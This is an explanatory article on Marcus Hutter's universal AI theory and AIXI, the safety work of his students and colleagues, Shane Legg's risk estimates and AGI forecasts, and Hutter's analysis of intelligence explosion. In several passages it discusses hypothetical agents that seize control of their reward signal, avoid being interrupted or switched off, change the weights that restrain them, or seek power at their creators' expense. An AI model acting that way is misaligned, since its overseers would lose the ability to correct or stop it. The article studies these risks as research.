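# AI safety research and views on risk from the universal AI school

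## What is universal AI, and who worked on it?

Universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI, is a mathematical theory of an agent that would do as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter, who has degrees in physics and computer science, founded it around 2000 by combining two theories. The first was Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which gives a starting probability to every hypothesis a computer can express. The second was sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time. The result is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by a single equation, which nobody can build because no computer can evaluate that equation.

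An exact definition of a perfect reward-maximiser is useful for safety research because it lets people work out, and sometimes prove, what such a machine would do, including when its designers have made a mistake. Several people who learned the theory from Hutter, or worked on it with him, went on to study these questions.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from a different question, asking which problems would remain for a designer with unlimited computing power. Playing perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has written down exactly what those problems are. He offers AIXI as a candidate for the missing definition.

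### Agents, environments and rewards

The theory uses the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen so far. The environment, written μ, determines the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can.

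Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this with a game in *Universal Intelligence*. An agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a policy that keeps count of the results and switches its guess will eventually earn more. The agent isn't told about the bias and has to learn about it from its observations and rewards.

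Legg and Hutter explain why a goal is conveyed by a number alone by comparing the agent to a dog in training, since a trainer can't explain the task to a dog but can give it treats selectively. Hutter expected that people would eventually be the ones giving the agent its rewards, in a setting where "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The reward is then the designers' only way to control what the agent pursues, so the agent's incentive to take control of the reward signal became a major topic in the safety work.

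Much of ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant to the future (the Markov assumption). Universal AI drops this assumption and lets both the policy and the environment depend on the whole history. It also doesn't assume that the agent can return to a situation it has left. This makes the theory far more general, but also makes its theorems harder to prove.

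### The universal prior

If the designers knew μ, they would only need to calculate the expected total reward of every policy and choose the best one. Hutter himself says this part is unremarkable. When μ is unknown, the agent needs a set of world-models and a degree of belief in each one before it sees any evidence. Each world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of every observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action.

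Solomonoff's proposal was to admit every computable hypothesis and weight it by the length of its program. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior of some data x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

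Here U is the universal computer, p ranges over the programs whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

A sequence from Legg and Hutter's paper shows how this works. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule "twice the position", which predicts 10 next. They also fit the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which predicts 58. Suppose the first rule takes a 10-bit program and the second a 13-bit one (real programs would be longer, and the gap between them wider). Their starting weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. Both programs fit all four numbers, so the odds don't change, and an agent with only these two hypotheses would expect 10 with probability 8/9. If the next number is 58, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. When hypotheses give probabilities instead of firm predictions, the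 agent shifts its belief gradually, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened.

Solomonoff proved a bound on the error of predictions made with this prior. The bound applies to the expected squared gap between the predicted and true probability of each next bit, summed over all time. If the true source is computable, this total stays below about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. For a source whose shortest description is 1,000 bits, the total is at most roughly 350, plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the gap has to shrink towards zero, but the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. A predictor can be nearly perfect for a million steps and badly wrong at the next one without violating it.

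### The AIXI rule

AIXI uses the universal prior to choose actions. In cycle k, with actions a, observations o and rewards r, and with m as the last cycle that counts, it picks

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over every program q that, given the actions a₁ to a_m, would output exactly these observations and rewards: the real ones up to now and one imagined continuation. Programs that contradict the past drop out. The sum of the remaining weights measures how plausible that continuation is.
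- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until cycle m in that continuation.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then take the best action in the light of it.
- The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, sees what happens, and does the whole calculation again.

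In the earlier example, two programs survive, with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. Suppose the agent must now choose between left and right. The shorter program predicts a total reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. The expected reward is then 8/9 for left and 5/9 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program predicted 10 for right instead of 5, the expected reward for right would be 10/9, and AIXI would go right even though that program is eight times less likely to be correct. The formula also includes the value of an action that sacrifices little reward and first reveals which program is correct, because the later maxima are taken after the observation, so AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity.

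None of this makes AIXI safe even for itself. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty 10-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had never spotted the pattern might have survived. Legg and Hutter use the story to distinguish the choice that is intelligent, given what one knows, from the choice that succeeds. It also helps show why guarantees are weaker for agents than for predictors, because an agent may not get a second try after a mistake, as a predictor does.

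Hutter therefore could not extend the prediction bounds to agents. He showed that no universal agent, including AIXI, can achieve the best possible average reward in every environment. He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He also claimed that AIXI is "universally optimal" in a fuller sense, and expected this claim to hold.

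Hutter also assumes that the agent and environment are two separate machines that exchange symbols, each with a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can therefore read or damage the agent's reasoning, but a physical computer does not have this protection.

### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the theory around and used it to grade agents. After collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, they settled on an informal one, roughly an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalised it as universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

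$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string:

$$K(x) := \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a short loop prints them. A long random string has a K close to its own length. To apply K to an environment, Legg and Hutter put all computable environments in a numbered list and take the complexity of the number. (K depends slightly on the choice of universal machine, and Υ inherits the dependence.)

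The resulting ranking is mostly what one would hope for. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside one fairly complex environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation scores higher. Looking ahead also helps. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the reward that resting would have given in that cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except for occasional random climbs.

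AIXI has the highest possible score almost by definition. Υ adds up expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and AIXI is the agent that maximises that sum. (Hutter's formula counts every program, while Υ counts only the shortest, but Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper describes AIXI with Υ's weighting.) Legg and Hutter say they derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built from AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence of its intelligence, because it shows intelligence only if Υ is a good definition of it.

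Critics have objected to how Υ weights environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Legg and Hutter's defence, that people generally regard the razor as rational and that IQ tests reward its use, is weak. The dispute matters less for prediction than it seems, because any prior that gives the truth some weight will eventually predict well, and the razor only affects how many errors it makes first. It matters a great deal for Υ, because the weights combine an agent's performance in infinitely many environments into one number, and different weights could rank a different agent highest.

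Nobody can compute Υ or run AIXI. One reason is that K can't be computed. A search may keep finding shorter programs for a string, but some candidates will always still be running, and no general method can determine which of them will ever finish. The search can therefore get closer to K from above, but there is no general way to confirm that it has reached K. For this reason, Legg and Veness (2011) had to approximate Υ when they tried to turn it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

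The other reason is the planning, because with four possible actions and three possible responses the tree of futures grows twelvefold in each cycle and has nearly 4 × 10²¹ branches after 20 cycles. Hutter also designed a computable variant, AIXItl. In a sense he makes precise, it does at least as well as any agent limited to computation time t and program length l. AIXItl's computation time is of the order of t × 2^l, so allowing programs to be 100 bits longer, about a dozen characters of text, multiplies it by about 10³⁰.

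Legg (2008) writes in his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that attempts to scale the theory down had produced no practical algorithm that the mainstream adopted, and that its main use so far had been as a theoretical tool for studying the properties of superintelligent machines. He adds his own findings that a simple algorithm cannot be an extremely powerful general predictor and that, although very powerful complex ones exist, no one can prove that a particular algorithm is one of them.

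### The people

Hutter developed AIXI at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence near Lugano in Switzerland. By the end of 2007 he was at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and at NICTA, an Australian research centre. According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he moved to DeepMind in London in 2019 and is now a Senior Staff Researcher there and an Honorary Professor at ANU.

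Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student, started at IDSIA in 2003 and defended his thesis at the University of Lugano on 17 June 2008. The university's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), names Hutter as research advisor and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA as co-advisor. Two years later Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to a profile in TIME, he later led its technical safety team for artificial general intelligence and recruited Hutter. The first safety question Legg raised, in the last chapter of his thesis, was whether building superintelligent machines is a good idea at all.

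Jan Leike took his doctorate at ANU. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), he thanks Hutter for forcing him to be absolutely rigorous and for developing the theory without which the thesis would not have existed. He then worked on how to train an agent on people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody can write down a suitable reward. This work was published in 2017, with Legg as a co-author.

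Tom Everitt and Michael Cohen later studied the theory, and both published with Hutter, according to ML Anthology's bibliography *Hutter, Marcus*. Everitt asked what happens when the reward an agent receives differs from the one its designers meant to send. Cohen asked whether one can design a powerful agent that has nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

Laurent Orseau was a colleague and collaborator. Legg thanks him in the 2008 thesis, and Leike thanks him for proofreading in 2016. He wrote a 2017 paper on corrupted reward with Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and Legg (listed in ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane*). He had earlier proposed agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. His best-known safety question is whether people can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption.

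"School" is a loose label for these teachers, students and co-authors. They share a formalism, but using it doesn't commit anyone to a forecast about AI or to a particular remedy. They also don't treat AIXI as settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it, and they extend the mathematics to agents with goals other than reward. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), again including Hutter, drop the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. Their agent treats itself as part of the world and has to predict its own actions along with everything else.

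## What did Shane Legg say about catastrophic risk?

Shane Legg was writing about dangerous AI on his blog before he finished his doctorate. Around 2006 he sketched a proof that nobody could ever prove an AI to be "friendly", then the usual word for an AI that would stay safe for people however intelligent it became. The proof failed. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, written about ten years later, argues for much the same conclusion but concedes that Legg's sketch "wasn't solid".

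A reader's comment under that essay reconstructs the argument. To prove that an AI is both powerful and safe, one has to prove, among other things, that it is powerful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, seems to block that step for the strongest algorithms, so the whole proof is out of reach. (Legg's later theorem about predictors, in his thesis, also relies on Gödel, but it is a separate result.)

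The same comment contains a good reply, which is that it is enough to assume the AI is powerful and prove that it is then safe. Much of the later safety work on universal agents has this form, because its theorems start from an agent that is optimal by definition.

That left the question of whether safety needs a proof. The commenter was confident that his laptop wouldn't burst into flames, though he had no proof. Nintil's author answered that engineers get this kind of confidence in a bridge by designing it for about 1.5 times the expected load. He doubted that a similar margin would work for an AI, which could recognise itself as an object in the world and change the weights its designers had put there to restrain it.

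### The thesis and the Halloween talk

Legg's argument had become more modest by 2008, when he wrote in the last chapter of his thesis that nobody can rule out superintelligent machines, and that the consequences would be so large that even a small probability calls for serious thought now. He doesn't try to show that such machines will come, or when.

Legg argues that such machines are possible largely by comparing brains with hardware. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are about a micrometre wide and transmit at up to 75 metres per second. The wires on a microchip were already 20 times thinner and carried signals 4 million times faster. Machines could also copy knowledge to each other instead of teaching it. Legg thinks that if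 the brain is a physical machine, it would be odd for it to be the most intelligent one possible, since machines already fly higher and move faster than any animal. He admits that none of this shows that people could design a more intelligent one.

Legg also wouldn't predict which approach would lead to advanced AI. He thought a theoretical breakthrough might come from AIXI or any of a dozen other techniques, including neural networks, but that its timing was impossible to predict. Another approach, simulating a brain, would be slow but wouldn't require anyone to understand how the whole brain works, because a faithful copy of the neurons and their connections should behave like the original.

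In the theory of universal AI, a machine with a very high universal intelligence score would be powerful by definition, which is why the stakes are so high. Legg writes at the end of his thesis that if anything ever approaches absolute power, such a machine would come close. He adds that careful preparation might avert a disaster and even bring an age of great prosperity. But a small chance of an immense loss is a reason to prepare only if something useful can be done in advance, and Legg soon had doubts about how much could be done.

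On Halloween 2009, in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, Legg presented a scenario that dated the problem to the early 2020s. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of his 43 slides. Legg assumed that by then desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second), and that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, and understand the brain's reward-learning system fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. The most promising groups would get access to the supercomputers of the day, which he expected to run at an exaflop. An algorithm that was almost at the human level on a desktop would suddenly have a thousand times as much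 computing power, and there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

Part of Legg's evidence was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that had learned tic-tac-toe, small mazes and Pac-Man with no strategies built in. AI development then took a different route from the one he expected. The systems that took the lead in the early 2020s were language models trained on vast amounts of text, not copies of the brain's architecture, and they needed large computers from the start. But his worry that capable systems would arrive before anyone knew how to make them safe doesn't depend on the route.

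### The 2011 interview

In 2011 Legg answered questions from an interviewer for the blogging site LessWrong, who was emailing experts about their views on the risks of AI. One question was about the probability of "negative" and of "extremely negative" consequences "as a result of badly done AI". The interviewer defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering.

Legg said the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and technology would probably play a part, but that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a summary of a 2017 press profile, quotes this reply but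 stops just before the numbers.

The question was about badly made AI, so the range isn't Legg's probability that AI will kill everyone. He didn't estimate how likely AI was to be badly made. If that chance were 50%, for instance, the probability of extinction by this route would be between 2.5% and 25%.

Legg thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely. He expected that nobody would deliberately build a machine to maximise suffering, and that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently".

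Two of his other answers help explain why the range was so wide. Asked how quickly a human-level AI could improve itself to a vastly superhuman level, he said that its builders would probably do the first part of the scaling and that the machine would take over later. After that, progress "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each increase in computing power. The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before they build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky" until they did. One reader objected that understanding a machine isn't the same as building it, and that researchers could study a whole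 class of designs and check that it was safe before trying any of them. This is a fair point about designs that researchers can already write down, such as AIXI, but it helps less with a machine that nobody yet knows how to design.

Legg was uncertain about the size of the risk, but he ranked AI first among the threats to humanity this century. An engineered pathogen came "a close second", though he said he knew little about the subject. He wanted much more money for work on the risks of AI, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few people took seriously the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, an arms race might follow if large companies or governments started to panic in secret.

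### The forecast

In the same interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that no global catastrophe halted progress. He had by then held the 2028 estimate for about ten years. He told TIME that he had settled on it while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a Chinese report of a 2023 podcast interview, he took from the book the claims that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades.

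Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, quotes a blog post from that December in which Legg predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg thought that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Al Fin objected that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, so researchers would need longer because they had no working example to copy. This objection is at most a reason to expect a delay, since Al Fin accepted that machines might reach human-level intelligence in a different way.

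On 31 December 2011 Legg restated the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself then has a long tail of late dates. The mode is the single most likely date, and the mean is the average over all possible dates, which the tail pulls upwards. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, then

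$$\text{mode}=e^{\mu-\sigma^2},\qquad \text{median}=e^{\mu},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

Counted from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17. This makes σ about 0.36 and the median about 16 years, so the curve reaches 50% in 2027, close to the date Legg gave in his 2011 interview. But it reaches 90% in about 2036, about 14 years earlier than the 2050 he gave in the interview.

He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that had learned nearly all of these abilities for itself. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm. It came close to his description, but it lacked hearing and arrived about three years late.

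### DeepMind

By the time of the interview, Legg had already helped found a company to build AGI, which he considered the greatest risk of the century. His chicken-and-egg answer suggests one way to reconcile his work with his concern. If safety research needs a concrete understanding of AGI, people who care about safety have a reason to help develop it, although doing so adds another competitor to the race he feared.

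Legg's concern affected how DeepMind worked. TIME reports that when he interviewed applicants, he often talked about how soon AGI might arrive and what the risks were, partly to see how they reacted, and that many found it "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, later the company's chief operating officer, said talking to him had made her worry about her children's future. When Google bought DeepMind for a reported $400 million, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. NZEDGE reports that by 2017 the safety work Legg led included a "big red button" for stopping machines that misbehave.

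By 2023 he had become much more hopeful about safety. In 2009 he had expected no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend by 2028. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI by that date. If the two were independent, the chance of having AGI in 2028 without a solution would be 15%.

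One of his reasons was that later work had dealt with difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI systems to understand human values. This is progress, but a system can understand human values without acting on them. AIXI, the agent in the theory Legg helped to develop, would understand its designers' wishes as well as any agent could and still pursue its reward. The same profile quotes Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and advocacy group, who thought that risks as large as those Legg acknowledged justified halting development.

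### From 2025 to November 2026

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, from December 2025, reports his earlier 50 percent estimate, now applied to a more exact target. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. To qualify, a system would have to pass a broad set of these tasks, and teams with full access to its details would then have to search for months without finding a weak point. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. It would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

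The forecast therefore changed more than the constant 50% suggests. On the 2011 log-normal curve, if human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, it had only about a one in three chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so keeping the forecast at 50% in effect made it bolder. But minimal AGI is probably an easier target than the less precisely defined "human-level machine intelligence" of 2011, which would make the forecast less bold. It is unclear from the public statements which change is larger.

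On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate about AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, its directors are Demis Hassabis, James Manyika (Google's president of research, labs, technology and society) and Legg, who is also managing editor. Their launch essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and "loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a possible one. One of the first three essays is about AI safety.

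Legg told the Financial Times at the time of the launch that AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for the industry to slow, but not pause, the release of its most advanced models. CNA reports that Legg thought this "worth considering". He also said that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, and that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

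About two months later, in November, Legg raised the probability from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. It gave both figures as "before 2028", where earlier reports had "by 2028". The change came during a run of scientific results obtained with AI, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude. By 27 November the proof had passed the main independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised it, and other results were still awaiting independent review.

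Results like these may have been Legg's reason, but they are better evidence for some of the abilities he requires of full AGI than for minimal AGI. Minimal AGI requires a system with no weak points on ordinary tasks, and according to the institute's launch essay in September, current systems still failed at some basic ones. Legg has not publicly given a comparable series of estimates of the danger. He still treats loss of control as a serious possibility, but he has not publicly replaced the range of 5% to 50%.

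### Schmidhuber's disagreement

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Legg's co-advisor at IDSIA, also expects machines far more intelligent than people, but he is much less afraid of them. In talks and interviews he has argued that intelligent beings are mostly interested in others who share their goals, so superintelligent AIs would pay attention mainly to each other. They would also have a reason to leave Earth, since most matter and energy is in space. As curious scientists, they would want to study life and would therefore protect it, at least until they understood it. A reader of Legg's 2011 interview similarly argued that any intelligent agent would keep some humans for their historical value, but expected them to be a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem.

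A machine could harm people without being interested in them, just as builders who destroy an ants' nest usually have nothing against ants. Even if space holds most of the resources, the nearest ones to an AI built on Earth would be here, and people would be using them. An AI's curiosity would give people only limited protection, because a scientist can study a species without preserving most of it. A reward-maximiser like AIXI would also have a reason to be interested in people, since they could switch it off or stop its reward. Legg and Schmidhuber agree that machines are unlikely to be cruel on purpose. Schmidhuber finds that reassuring, while Legg concluded only that the end would be quick. Hutter also saw a danger to humans who remained outside an accelerating virtual world, even if nobody inside it wished them harm.

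## Can intelligence explode inside a fast-running virtual world?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguished speed from intelligence. He thought computers might become enormously faster this century. He was less sure that intelligence would grow with speed, and he doubted that anyone, inside the machines or outside them, could tell whether it had.

Hutter wrote the paper in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that once machines are slightly more intelligent than people, far more intelligent machines are likely to follow. Hutter agreed with almost everything Chalmers had written, but he thought the argument needed an account of what intelligence is, which Chalmers had not relied on.

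### Chalmers's argument and Solomonoff's law

The basic idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better one, and so on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with three premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, probably within centuries.
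- Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He adds to each premise the condition that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. A war or a decision not to build successors might stop them.

The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain approaches only about 21%. Chalmers thinks that such diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle within the argument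 itself. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

None of this requires faster computers. The argument for a speed explosion is separate, and Hutter calls it the most compelling reason to expect a singularity. He attributes it to Ray Solomonoff and gives it in the words of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who published his version in 1996. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are AIs running on those computers, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months:

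$$2+1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\cdots=4\text{ years}$$

The AIs do two years of work in each of these periods. After ten doublings they have lived through 20 years and run 1,024 times as fast as at the start. About 34 hours of the four outside years remain, and the rest of the AIs' endless future has to fit into them. If each new machine were also 10% more intelligent, as Chalmers supposes in one example, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

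Solomonoff's own model was more careful. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, writes c for the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx,\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac$$

In the first equation, the community grows as money buys more machines, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733, so the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. The community then becomes infinitely large after 4.62 years if R is 1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

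Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer hold. For an intermediate rate of spending, where the infinity comes after about 11 years, he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

Yudkowsky (1998) soon played down his version too, explaining in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity*, that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and didn't consider it a plausible scenario. Nothing guarantees that the doublings will continue forever, and the passage leaves out increases in intelligence as distinct from speed. In a later report, Yudkowsky said the main issue is how much an AI gains when it reinvests its thinking in larger, faster or better-designed minds. Solomonoff's law can't settle this, because it assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work.

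### What the extra computing power is for

Hutter assumes that a computer can simulate everything in nature, including brains. He imagines software copies of human minds living in a virtual world like Second Life. He calls these copies insiders. The outsiders are ordinary people who watch at ordinary speed. What happens to intelligence depends on how the virtual world uses its computing power.

If the amount of computing power is fixed, Hutter expects a society much like the present one, with its own inventions, fashions and art, and perhaps sudden upheavals. Insiders could copy things easily but couldn't build faster computers. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible even if they keep improving their algorithms, but he gives almost no argument. Fixed computing power very probably rules out infinite intelligence, but Hutter's own definition of an intelligence explosion only requires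 intelligence to rise rapidly to far beyond the human level. Copies of human brains are unlikely to be the most intelligent programs their computers could run, so better algorithms might make the insiders much more intelligent.

Suppose computing power grows and speeds up the whole virtual world evenly. The insiders notice no change within their world, because their thoughts and clocks speed up together. If they can see the outside world, they see it slow down. At 1,000 times the original speed, an inner day lasts 86 seconds outside, and an outsider who takes ten seconds to answer a question keeps the insiders waiting for almost three hours. To the insiders, outsiders seem slower but no less intelligent. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut falling into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, while a distant observer would wait forever to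 see her disappear. In the virtual world, the insiders have endless time, all of which passes within a finite time on the outside observer's clock.

The extra computing power could instead support more inhabitants. Each would be no faster than before, so Hutter expects their individual intelligence to stay bounded. The society would produce more inventions per year, and it might count as a single mind, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter isn't convinced that a society keeps getting more intelligent as it grows, since he sees no clear link between how many people make a decision and how intelligent it is.

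Solomonoff concluded that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. He reasoned that people share their ideas mostly in words, a very narrow channel, while the parts of one machine could access each other's work rapidly and in full detail. Ants and committees can't share their thoughts in this way, so they are weak evidence about how well software minds would work together.

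Finally, the extra power could speed up only the agent or only its environment, and either would change the agent's decisions. A doctor who thought 1,000 times faster would have far more time to consider each test result, so she would reason better, but she would get less new information per hour of thinking. If only the laboratory sped up, she would be better informed but have no extra time to think. Hutter expects both kinds of improvement to reach a limit. A limited mind can use only so much information, and a limited amount of information supports only so much thinking, though he is less sure of the second claim.

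Speed and intelligence are therefore hard to separate, as Hutter admits. Many AI algorithms produce better answers the longer they run, so a faster computer lets them make better decisions before a deadline. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that always gives the same answers. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure gives both the same score, even if one needs a millisecond for every move and the other a year, because it counts cycles of interaction and not how long each one takes. It can ignore time only because the theory's environments wait for the agent to act, unlike a real opponent or fire.

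### The view from outside

Hutter describes two ways the virtual world could grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a more and more efficient computer until it reaches the best design physics allows. In an outward explosion, the computers stay equally efficient but take up more and more matter.

During an inward explosion, outsiders could at first record what the insiders do and play it back in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Later their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only rough quantities such as heat. Insiders might slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can take in only so much. People could add computing hardware to their brains, but the artificial part would grow until the biological part hardly mattered, so they would gradually become insiders.

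Hutter supports this picture with a result from information theory that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. A program can use any visible pattern in a file to shorten it, so a file that no program can shorten has no visible pattern. Insiders would have good reasons to compress their data, since this saves memory and reveals regularities. Hutter suggests that a society may become harder to distinguish from noise as it grows more intelligent.

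This is a good reason to think that outsiders couldn't read the insiders' memory, but a weaker reason to think that they would see only noise. An outsider who had the decompression program could read the files, and messages that must survive errors need some repetition. More importantly, compression changes how insiders store data but has little effect on what they do. Hutter himself expects them to send out designs for better computers and for the factories that make them. Outsiders would see those factories, even if they couldn't understand what the computers were doing.

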